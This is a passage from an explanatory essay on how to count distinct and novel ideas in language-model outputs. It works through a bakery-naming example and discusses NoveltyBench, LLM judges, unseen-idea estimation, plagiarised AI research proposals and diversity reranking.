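| Our Daily Bread, The Daily Bread Co. | Yes | 0.60 |
| Rise & Shine Bakery, Flour Power Bakery | No | 0.80 |
| Golden Crust, Crusts of Gold | Yes | 1.00 |

On the original twenty lines, a cut-off of 0.7 gives the right answer, eleven, but the invented names show that this was luck. Any cut-off that merges the two Daily Breads also merges The Golden Crust with The Upper Crust, a pun on social class. Connecting Golden Crust with Crusts of Gold would take a cut-off of at least 1.

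Comparing pairs of adjacent words instead of single words separates The Upper Crust from The Golden Crust, but then Proof and The Proof have no overlap. When Zhang and colleagues built NoveltyBench, they tried BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores based on shared runs of words, and found that the scores differed from people's judgements.

### Comparing the meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The embedding distance is 1 minus the similarity. This test will probably match Golden Crust with Crusts of Gold.

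Its weakness is that similarity reflects everything two texts have in common, including their topic and format. Twenty short English names for a bakery are already alike in both. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which re-examines a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues. The earlier paper had treated similarities above 0.8 as a sign that models were converging on the same ideas. Pairs of answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. The eleven bakery ideas form 55 pairs, so at the same rates a cut-off of 0.8 would wrongly merge 11 to 18 of those pairs. Models do seem to repeat themselves beyond this effect, since the same-prompt pairs in Jiang's data passed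 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

Embeddings also don't determine the number of groups. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three standard grouping methods to 2,150 metaphors about time collected from 43 models. One method produced 42 or 44 groups, depending on how much of each embedding it used. The other two produced five and four.

They therefore had a language model read another 750 metaphors and label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. To summarize such a lopsided collection, they used the effective number of ideas:

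effective number = exp(−Σ *q* ln *q*)

where *q* is each idea's share of the total. If all ideas are equally common, this equals the plain count, and it falls as a few ideas take over. The bakery list has eleven ideas but an effective number of about 9.1, because three of them fill more than half the lines. The time metaphors had an effective number of 6.2 when every comparison counted, and only 1.9 among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor.

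Some researchers skip the grouping and report the average distance between answers. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) did this in *Creativity Benchmark* for marketing ideas, which are close to the bakery case. They collected ten answers per prompt from each of 16 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied answers. But an average can mislead. Ten different names, each 0.3 from the others, have an average distance of 0.30, while five copies each of two names 0.6 apart have an average of 0.33, so the repeated names score as more varied.

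Differences in length and formatting can also be mistaken for variety. In a pilot for the one-word test, an embedding measure identified Baidu's Ernie 4.5 as the clearest outlier in content. Parikh read the answers and found that the distance came from their length and formatting. When limited to one word, Ernie gave more conventional answers than most models.

### Learning the judgement from people

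NoveltyBench is meant to capture the judgement a person would make. It counts two answers as functionally equivalent if someone who has seen one gains nothing from seeing the other. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, then trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The classifier is DeBERTa, a fairly small language model that outputs a judgement instead of text. The main text of their paper gives its accuracy as 79%, but an appendix gives 71%.

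The benchmark also has 1,100 prompts. Its makers wrote 100 of them, which ask for random choices, facts with many correct answers, creative writing or opinions, and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected prompts that seemed to allow varied answers, and agreed with human labels on 85% of a sample.

A model answers each prompt ten times in separate calls. The program takes the answers in order and compares each one with a randomly chosen member of every existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The first score is the number of classes among *k* answers:

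distinct_*k* = number of different classes among *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ

A model could do well on this by producing ten different but useless answers, so the second score includes quality:

utility_*k* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*ᵏ) × Σ *p*ⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × *u*ᵢ

Here *uᵢ* is the quality of answer *i*, which another model scores from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The user's patience, *p*, is the probability that the user asks for another answer after each one. The benchmark sets *p* at 0.8, so later answers count for less. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as *u*.

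Suppose a model gives five answers in classes A, A, B, A and C, each of quality 8.

| Answer | Class | Weight | New? | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 1 | Yes | 8.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | No | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0.64 | Yes | 5.12 |
| 4 | A | 0.512 | No | 0 |
| 5 | C | 0.4096 | Yes | 3.28 |

The contributions add up to 16.40. Multiplying by the fraction in front, 0.2 / 0.67232 or about 0.297, gives a utility of 4.88. Five different answers of the same quality would score 8. If the same five answers were ordered A, B, C, A, A, the utility would rise to 5.81, although distinct₅ is 3 either way. Giving more credit to early variety suits a reader who stops as soon as something appeals, but it suits the bakery owner less well if she plans to read all twenty names before choosing.

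The classifier's errors affect both scores. If it misjudged one pair in five at random, it would sort ten answers with the same idea into about two classes on average, and ten different ideas into only about five and a half. The real errors can't be that random, because some models scored below two and others above six. Still, a difference of a few tenths between two models means little. The errors matter more if a developer uses such a classifier as a training reward, since the model may learn to produce whatever the classifier wrongly counts as new.

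### What models have scored

NoveltyBench's published results cover twenty models, mostly from 2024, and are now history. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
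| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

The leading commercial models mostly gave two or three distinct answers in ten. Larger models were usually less varied than smaller ones from the same family, although GPT-4o was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.2 1B was the most varied but had low utility because many of its answers were poor.

Zhang and colleagues also compared three models with people. Eight of the benchmark's makers each answered the 100 hand-written prompts, and Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro each answered every prompt eight times. The models' answers varied less than the people's when each answer came from a separate call. All three models roughly matched the people's variety when they could see their earlier answers and were asked for a different one. The people all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

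The public leaderboard of NoveltyBench lists every distinct count exactly 1.00 higher than the paper does. The paper's figures appear correct, because the developers of Inspect Evals, a separate collection of model tests, got a similar result when they re-implemented the benchmark. Their score for GPT-4o mini in December 2025 was 2.62, compared with 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the leaderboard.

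Newer NoveltyBench scores are scarce. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, report 3.09 distinct answers out of ten for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 7.35 for a version of Llama 3.1 trained for variety. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects scores from several creativity benchmarks but has no NoveltyBench score for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

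Parikh's one-word test, which covers recent models, gave each model eight tries at the same prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 1.4 different answers on average, GPT-6 Astra about 1.6, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 about 5. Across all 105 models, "oak" made up 95% of the trees named. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer had a larger share among models than among people. These figures aren't comparable with NoveltyBench's, because one-word categories often have an obvious favourite, but they suggest that separate calls to the newest models still return much the same answer.

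### Telling a judge what kind of difference matters

NoveltyBench applies one classifier to every prompt, but what makes a second answer useful depends on the task. For example, two solutions to a maths problem should reach the same result and may usefully differ in method, while two stories should differ in more than their wording. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort prompts into eight types and define a meaningful difference for each. A language model then judges whether two answers are equivalent, given the prompt and the definition for its type.

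To test these judges, Jain and colleagues recruited 22 annotators, who labelled 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o as "same" or "different". Eleven annotators had only the general idea of a meaningful difference, and the other eleven also had the definition for each type of task. There were 15 pairs for each of seven task types. The researchers dropped the eighth type, maths problems, because several annotators said they didn't know enough maths to judge them. The majority votes of the two groups had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions mostly match what people already think.

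The next table shows how closely each automatic test agreed with the majority of annotators who had only the general instruction. The compression test is based on how much a file-compression program can shrink two answers joined together.

| Test | All 105 pairs | Creative writing only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.90 | 0.74 |
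| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Word distance | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Compression | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The judges did clearly better overall. Much of their advantage came from tasks where the difference is easy to state. When the task was to name a Harry Potter book, for example, all three agreed perfectly with the majority, while the NoveltyBench classifier scored only 0.13. In creative writing, embedding distance did better than two of the three judges, but people also agreed with each other least often, so there was less of a consensus to match. With 15 pairs per type, a few different votes could change the order.

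Jain and colleagues also told the judges the correct type for each prompt, an advantage the judges would lack in ordinary use. The type of the bakery request isn't obvious. If it is a question with many correct answers, Golden Crust and Butter Lane are different answers. If it is creative writing, sameness depends on elements such as tone and theme, and a judge could reasonably call the two names the same because both are warm, plain and suggest fresh baking, even though the owner would probably want both.

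A model that is good at judging whether two items are the same may still be poor at judging which is better. When Bhat and colleagues asked language models which of two marketing ideas was better, the resulting rankings correlated only weakly and inconsistently with those of 678 advertising and marketing professionals.

Jain and colleagues used the same eight types to get more varied answers. The model first classifies the prompt, then receives a request for the kind of difference that suits that type. For a story, the request is for new creative elements. For a question with one correct answer, the instruction is to keep the answer the same. The table shows how many of five answers from Claude 4 Sonnet the judges considered different under three conditions: separate calls, a follow-up request for only "a different response", and a follow-up request tailored to the task.

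| Type of task | What should differ | Separate calls | "A different response" | Tailored request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question with one correct answer | Nothing | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Question with many correct answers | The answer | 1.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Random choice | The option | 2.14 | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| Problem with one solution | The method | 1.04 | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Open-ended problem or design | The solution or method | 1.40 | 4.02 | 4.94 |
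| Encyclopedia-style question | The factual perspective | 1.13 | 1.57 | 3.13 |
| Creative writing | Creative elements | 1.47 | 2.98 | 4.62 |
| Advice or opinion | The viewpoint | 1.25 | 2.98 | 4.11 |

The tailored request helped most where "different" is vague. It also reduced variety where variety would mean a wrong answer. This reduction was sharper with GPT-4o, which gave 2.19 different answers to questions with one correct answer when asked for a different response, and 1.06 with the tailored request. Quality, which the judges graded against a checklist for each prompt, fell very little.

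The method depends on the model classifying the prompt correctly in the first step. The three commercial models classified 82% to 86% of prompts correctly, but Mistral 7B, a small open model, classified only 46% correctly. On questions with one correct answer, Mistral did worse with the tailored request, giving an average of 1.57 different answers instead of 1.15.

The row for random choices contains a different kind of mistake. One of its example prompts is a roll of a six-sided die. Five fair rolls show about 3.6 different numbers on average, and all five differ only about 9% of the time. This scoring gives a perfect result to a method that returns five different numbers every time, even though that method over-applies distinctness. NoveltyBench has the same problem with its twenty-sided die.

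### From pairs to a count

All of these tests compare two items at a time, but the owner wants to know how many different names she has. It is easy to get a count from these comparisons if sameness is transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Exact match is transitive, but tests based on a cut-off or a judgement may not be.

Suppose the list also contained Golden Crumb. A judge might say that Golden Crumb is the same as both Golden Crust and Crumb, but that Golden Crust and Crumb are different. Each judgement is reasonable, but together they don't determine whether the three count as one name or two.

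Jain and colleagues link every pair that the judge labels the same, then count the connected groups. Golden Crumb matches both of the other names, so all three form one group and the count is one. The order of the names doesn't affect the count, but a single wrong link can merge two large groups. The owner's twenty lines include 174 pairs with different ideas. A judge that wrongly matched 5% of those pairs would create about nine false links, and ten could merge all eleven ideas into one if each link joined two separate groups.

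NoveltyBench's procedure can count one name or two, depending on the order of the names and on chance. If Golden Crumb comes last, Golden Crust and Crumb are already in separate classes, so the count is two. If Golden Crumb comes first or second, it shares a class with one of the other names before the last name is checked. The program then compares the last name with a random member of that class. It is equally likely to pick Golden Crumb, which gives a count of one, or the other name, which gives a count of two. The average over all possible orders is about 1.67.

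A grader can shuffle the answers several times, count the distinct ones each time, and report the spread. If the count changes a lot, the answers don't fall into clear groups, and reporting only one count would hide that.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

The owner may also want to know whether it is worth asking again. If the model's names keep recurring, she has probably seen most of what it will offer, but if most have appeared only once, there are probably more to come. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species they have missed. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

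The method needs separate calls, because a model writing a single list can avoid names it has already used. This example therefore assumes that the owner's twenty lines came from twenty calls. Seven ideas appeared once, Golden Crust appeared twice, Flour Power three times, and Rise & Shine and Daily Bread four times each. Here *n*ₛ is the number of ideas that appeared exactly *s* times.

If an idea turns up λ times on average in twenty calls, the chance of missing it in the first twenty is about e^(−λ), and the chance of seeing it in the next twenty is 1 − e^(−λ). Multiplying the two, expanding the result as a series and adding up over all ideas gives an estimate that uses only the counts:

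new ideas in twenty more calls ≈ *n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ − *n*₄ + … = 7 − 1 + 1 − 2 = 5

For *t* times as many calls, each *n*ₛ is multiplied by *t*ˢ, and the formula breaks down. For sixty more calls, *t* is 3 and the estimate is 21 − 9 + 27 − 162 = −123 new names. The smoothed Good–Turing estimator, which Li and colleagues use, prevents this by shrinking the later terms:

unseen(*t*) = *h*₁*n*₁ + *h*₂*n*₂ + … + *h*ₖ*n*ₖ, with *h*ₛ = −(−*t*)ˢ × P(at least *s* heads in *k* tosses)

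The coin in this formula lands heads with probability 1/(*t* + 1), and *k* sets how many terms to keep. The calculation below uses *k* = 6 and twenty more calls.

| Times an idea appeared | Number of such ideas | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | +0.984 | +6.89 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.891 | −0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.656 | +0.66 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.344 | −0.69 |

The total is about 6, so she could expect roughly six more ideas from another twenty calls. For sixty more calls, the estimate is about 12. Both figures are rough because they are based on so few names.

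Li and colleagues had far more data. They asked models for twenty mathematical theorems at a time, 30,000 times, and checked the answers against reference sites. GPT-3.5 named 868 valid theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But the estimated total was higher for GPT-4o (1,189) than for GPT-3.5 (1,064), because more of GPT-4o's theorems were rare.

The estimator was checked by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. But the estimated totals extrapolate to a hundred times as many answers, far beyond the range tested.

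They also asked each model 1,000 times to name a possible use for language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 696 different answers, with an estimated total of 3,013. Mistral 7B gave 658, with an estimated total of 3,155, and DeepSeek-V3 gave 17, with an estimated total of 48. A cut-off on embedding distance decided which answers were the same, so errors in that test affect the estimates. If the test wrongly splits one idea into several, more items appear only once, which raises the estimate of how many remain. For example, when the bakery list is counted as exact strings, 14 names appear once and three appear twice. The same formula then predicts about eleven new strings from the next twenty calls, compared with six new ideas.

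## Checking that an item is new to the asker or to the world

The bakery owner can expect roughly six more ideas from another twenty calls, but these are new only in the sense that the model hasn't produced them yet. Some may already be in her notebook, and others may already be in use by a shop in the next town. She can have the model check against her notebook by pasting its contents into the request. This is easy with three names, but language models have had trouble with a few hundred.

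### When the list of known items is long

In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2024) gave six language models a shuffled run of whole numbers with one missing and asked for the missing number. For 5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, 4, the answer is 2. The test lists started at 16 numbers and doubled in length. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, mostly did well with fewer than 128 numbers. Beyond 256, all of them became less accurate and much more often gave a number already on the list.

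A second test used the viewing history of a very active user of MovieLens, a film-rating site. The model received a list of films the user had watched, with one removed, and had to guess the missing film. Naming a different unlisted film wasn't really a failure, since the user might enjoy it, but naming a film already on the list was always a mistake. These mistakes also became more common as the list grew. Sileo puts the onset at around 100 items. This is a problem for users, who might reasonably expect longer lists to get them better suggestions.

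The same problem occurs in lists that a model writes itself. When Sileo asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 200 films released in 2022, the model listed many of them more than once.

Sileo ran the main tests in July 2024 on models that are now several generations old. Current models may handle much longer lists, so the figure of 100 items shouldn't be applied to them.

Sileo suggests that the cause is the fixed number of layers, or processing stages, that a language model passes its text through before it produces each token. Within those layers, the model must form an internal representation of a candidate item and compare it with every item on the list at once. Each layer can shift the candidate away from listed items, but a long list may require more layers than the model has. This is a conjecture, since Sileo didn't examine the models' internals.

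Sileo trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to come up with numbers missing from lists of fewer than 256 items. The model improved on similar lists but not on longer ones or on other kinds of item. Without that training, the same model did better when it was given a number and only had to say whether it was on the list. Its accuracy stayed at about 75% on lists of up to roughly 1,000 numbers, where guessing would give 50%. Checking whether a given item is on a list seems to be easier than coming up with one that isn't.

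An ordinary program is better still at checking, because it can compare a string with a list of any length without overlooking an entry. A developer can therefore let the model make suggestions, have a program reject the known ones, and ask again. The cost of this loop depends on the repetition rate *r*, the share of suggestions that are already on the list. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one new item is

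attempts = 1 / (1 − *r*)

That is about 1.1 attempts when *r* is 10%, two when it is 50%, and ten when it is 90%. The model also has to process the whole list again on each attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that the repetition rate is 10% for a user with 100 films and 80% for one with 1,000. The model then processes about 111 titles per new suggestion for the first user and 5,000 for the second, which is 45 times as many for a list ten times as long. If the model keeps suggesting the same film from the list, the attempts aren't independent and the loop can run for much longer.

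The program also makes mistakes wherever its test of sameness does, so one that compares strings will accept Flour Power Bakery as new. No program can check for names that the owner considered but never wrote down. Online shops have an advantage here because they at least have a record of what each customer has bought.

### Research ideas that somebody already had

Checking that an item is new to the world means comparing it with far more existing items than checking that it is new to the asker, and nobody has a complete list of them. Research ideas are a good place to study this problem because scientists publish their work and other scientists can recognize it.

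Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. Each prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. But a filter that discarded any idea whose embedding had a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one left only about 200 ideas per topic. New ideas became rarer as the run went on and eventually almost stopped.

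A list of thousands of titles is well past the length at which Sileo's models began to repeat listed items, so attention overflow may partly explain the result. The model may also have been running out of ideas, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. The figure of 200 could also be too low, because an idea late in the run is compared with thousands of earlier ones. If the check wrongly matched only one pair of different ideas in a thousand, independently each time, an idea compared with 2,000 earlier ones would have an 86% chance of being thrown out by mistake.

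Si and colleagues had 49 researchers write ideas and 79 researchers review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel. But a reviewer who finds an idea unfamiliar has compared it only with what they remember.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si's system, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers from a system called The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one in existing work step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers.

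Gupta and Pruthi contacted the researchers who wrote the supposed sources about every score of 4 or 5. Those researchers confirmed twelve cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. The figure is 36% if it includes cases where nobody could be reached. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

One confirmed case was a proposal among Si's published examples for measuring a model's uncertainty using a "resonance graph". The graph matched what a 2023 paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of the method matched too. Si's reviewers had given the proposal an average overall score of 6 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for the human idea presented alongside it.

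Experts who expect plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases researchers who wrote the source papers lowered a score by two points or more. The 24% already reflects those corrections. A more serious gap is that the experts didn't examine human proposals with the same suspicion. The study therefore shows that a good deal of this work wasn't new, but not that models borrow more than researchers do. The models it studied also date from 2024.

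Si's system had a filter for this problem. It searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and had Claude compare each proposal with the ten most similar papers. The filter removed only about 1% of proposals, and every new proposal that the experts scored 5 had passed it. To find out why such filters fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers, then measured how often two models detected the copying.

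| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the disguised versions. Both models usually recognized the copying when they were given the original paper, so the main difficulty was finding it. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, did worse, catching none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi submitted to them.

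Novelty is also only part of what makes an idea worth having. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea written by a person or a model. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects and rated the human ideas higher on many measures.

### Problems marked "open"

Mathematics would seem to avoid this difficulty, because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, and a solution to a listed problem ought to be new.

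In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, called this a misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers, and "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5's literature search was still useful, since it found papers that Bloom had missed.

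A year later OpenAI released results on a far larger scale. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI considers 63% of the 372, or about 234, fully solved. As with the bakery count, the total depends on whether one counts papers, problems or full solutions.

About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but it has no access to the literature, so a valid proof of a theorem published decades ago would also pass.

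In its announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI describes protocols for citations and revisions and promises better citations in future releases, but it doesn't describe a search for earlier solutions. The case for novelty therefore rests largely on the problems' reputation as open, which is better evidence for some problems than for others. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. So many specialists have worked on this function that an earlier proof could hardly have gone unnoticed. For an obscure question that few people have studied, "open" may mean little more than it did on Bloom's site.

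The zeta result also shows why it matters how finely we judge novelty. The theorem was new, but the method was less so. Leech and colleagues note that although the proof introduces a new sieve (a counting technique), its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. A mathematician who wants new theorems and one who wants new techniques could reasonably disagree about how novel the paper is.

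### The mathematics of "valid and unseen"

Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of the task in which the reference set and the grain are both given. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set it up as a game. A "language" in the game is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. An opponent secretly picks a language *K* from a list that both players know, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the generator has to produce a string of its own. If *S*ₜ is the set of strings revealed by step *t*, the generator's output *a*ₜ must satisfy

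*a*ₜ ∈ *K* and *a*ₜ ∉ *S*ₜ

The first condition makes the output valid and the second makes it novel. The generator gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct, and it succeeds if every output after some finite number of steps meets both conditions.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of languages, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it is infinite. This was surprising because work by Gold in 1967 and Angluin in 1980 had shown that a learner usually can't work out which language the opponent chose. An example shows why generating is easier. Suppose *K* contains either all strings or only those of even length, and every string so far has had even length. The learner can't tell which language *K* is, but a new string of even length is valid in both cases.

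The rule against repetition covers only the opponent's strings. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) points out that the original game lets a generator repeat its own outputs, so it requires novelty but not distinctness. For countable lists, the game can forbid these repeats without loss, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm never needs to repeat itself. But repeats do affect error rates. Suppose a generator outputs one valid string 90 times and ten different invalid strings once each. Its error rate is 10%, but ten of its eleven distinct strings are wrong. The paper therefore also studies a version of the game that forbids all repeats.

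A generator can also win while showing very little variety. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generator for English that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on forever. Every sentence is valid, unseen and different from the others. The original algorithm has a similar tendency, because it avoids errors by generating from smaller and smaller parts of the language. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) measures how much of the language a generator eventually covers and finds that the original algorithm's share can be zero. Kleinberg and Wei later designed an algorithm that always covers at least half, provided that the opponent eventually reveals every string. No algorithm can guarantee more under the strict novelty rule, since the opponent can reveal half of the strings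 first.

Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, relaxed the rule. If the generator may take any fixed share of its outputs from strings already revealed, even 1%, it can eventually cover the whole language. It may go on making errors, but their share of the output shrinks towards zero. This works because 1% of an endless output is still endless, so the generator has room to include every string that the opponent revealed first. This would suit someone who wants a complete list, but it wouldn't help the bakery owner, because the extra coverage consists of names she already has.

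Allowing occasional errors can help even when every output must be new. Suppose the opponent only ever reveals a tenth of the language. A generator that must eventually stop making errors is guaranteed to cover only 5% of the language. Strauss and colleagues show that this guarantee rises to 90% if the generator may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero. Their generator usually outputs safe strings but occasionally tries the next string from a list of all possible strings. Many of these guesses are invalid, but they eventually include every valid string the opponent never reveals.

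The total number of errors can be small when the list of languages is finite. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) give each of *N* languages a starting weight of 1, and the generator outputs the unseen string whose containing languages have the most total weight. A language's weight drops to zero if it doesn't contain the opponent's next string, and doubles if it contains that string but not the generator's output. Because the generator always picks the string with the most weight, the total weight never rises above *N*. The true language's weight doubles with every error, so after *M* errors it is 2ᴹ, and *M* can't exceed log₂ *N*. With 1,000 candidate languages, the generator makes at most nine errors.

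These theorems leave out most of what makes novelty hard to check in practice. The generator has an exact record of every string it must avoid, and two strings are the same only if they match character for character. Mehrotra and colleagues let the opponent include invalid examples, and they found that generation remains possible for every countable list only if the share of invalid examples tends to zero. But no version of the game requires the generator to first find out what the world already contains, or to decide whether a "resonance graph" is a new idea.

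### How much a failed search is worth

Outside the game, someone who wants to claim that an item is new has to supply these missing parts. Here is one way to do that for a name such as Proof, from the owner's list.

1. Fix the reference set, such as her notebook, the town's bakeries or a trademark register. If her request doesn't make clear which one matters, the model can ask.
2. Set the grain before searching, because it determines what to search for. If only an identical name would bother her, a search for "Proof" is enough. If a similar idea would too, the search should include The Proofing Room and Proof & Crumb.
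3. Search the reference set in several ways. A search for "resonance graph" would have missed the paper that described a weighted adjacency matrix.
4. Report what the search covered and what it left out, for example "no bakery registered as Proof in this county on 1 December; trading names, trademarks and neighbouring counties not searched".

The last step matters because a match and a failure to find one aren't equally informative. One bakery called Proof settles the question. A search that finds none may mean that there isn't one or that the search missed it. If *p* is the probability beforehand that an item already exists, and *d* is the probability that the search would find it if it did, then after an unsuccessful search

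P(exists | no match) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

This assumes that the search never reports a false match. Gupta and Pruthi's results give rough values for AI research proposals. If *p* is 24%, a proposal that passes Claude's search, which caught 51.3% of copies, still has a 13% chance of being unoriginal. The chance is 9% with GPT-4o's search and stays at 24% with a tool that catches nothing. The true figures are probably higher, because Gupta and Pruthi's test papers each copied a single source, which makes them easier to catch than a proposal that mixes several.

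The more items someone asks for, the less likely it is that all of them are new. If Claude's search finds no match for any of twenty proposals, but each still has an independent 13% chance of being unoriginal, the chance that all twenty are new is about 6%.

An unsuccessful search is much stronger evidence when the reference set is small and complete. If the owner's notebook holds every name she has considered, and a program finds no entry that reads "Proof", *d* is practically 1 and she can be confident that the exact name is new to her.

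## Choosing a varied set: search engines and recommender systems

A program that can recognize repeats and known items still has to choose which items to show. Search engines and recommender systems have long done this, picking a page of about ten results from thousands of candidates. Their methods work for any pool of candidates, including bakery names, as long as each candidate has a score.

The simplest method scores each item separately and lists the highest-scoring items first. Search engineers justify it with the probability ranking principle, which holds that an engine serves its user best by listing documents in order of how likely they are to be relevant. Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims (2008) point out in *Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits* that this works only if the relevance of one document doesn't depend on the others, but it usually does depend on them. If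 a page about Jaguar cars is no use to someone who searched for "jaguar", other pages about the cars probably aren't either.

The method also has no way to avoid copies. An exact copy of a highly relevant page is just as relevant as the original, so the two appear one after the other. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) cites an analysis of a large collection of .gov pages in which more than 17% of the documents were essentially duplicates of others.

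Items can be redundant without being copies. *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005) describes how Amazon customers who had bought many books by Hermann Hesse might find that their top five recommendations were all by Hesse. One of the researchers only ever got recommendations for books by Heinlein. Each recommendation was accurate, but such a list was poor for a reader who also liked travel books and historical novels.

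### Subtracting the overlap

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a fix that they called maximal marginal relevance. It builds the list one item at a time and subtracts a penalty for overlap with the items already on it. If *q* is the query and *S* is the set chosen so far, the next item is the *d* with the highest value of

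λ × relevance(*d*, *q*) − (1 − λ) × (largest similarity between *d* and any item in *S*)

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the formula gives the ordinary relevance ranking, and at 0 it ranks each item only by how much it differs from those before it.

Suppose the pool holds three bakery names, with invented relevance scores for how well each one suits the owner. Golden Crust has the highest relevance, so it comes first. The last column gives the other two names' scores after that choice, with λ at 0.5.

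| Name | Relevance | Similarity to Golden Crust | Marginal relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: Golden Crust | 0.90 | | Comes first |
| B: The Golden Crust | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.440 − 0.475 = −0.035 |
| C: Second Breakfast | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.300 − 0.050 = 0.250 |

The Golden Crust would come second on relevance alone. With the penalty, Second Breakfast comes second unless λ is above about 0.75.

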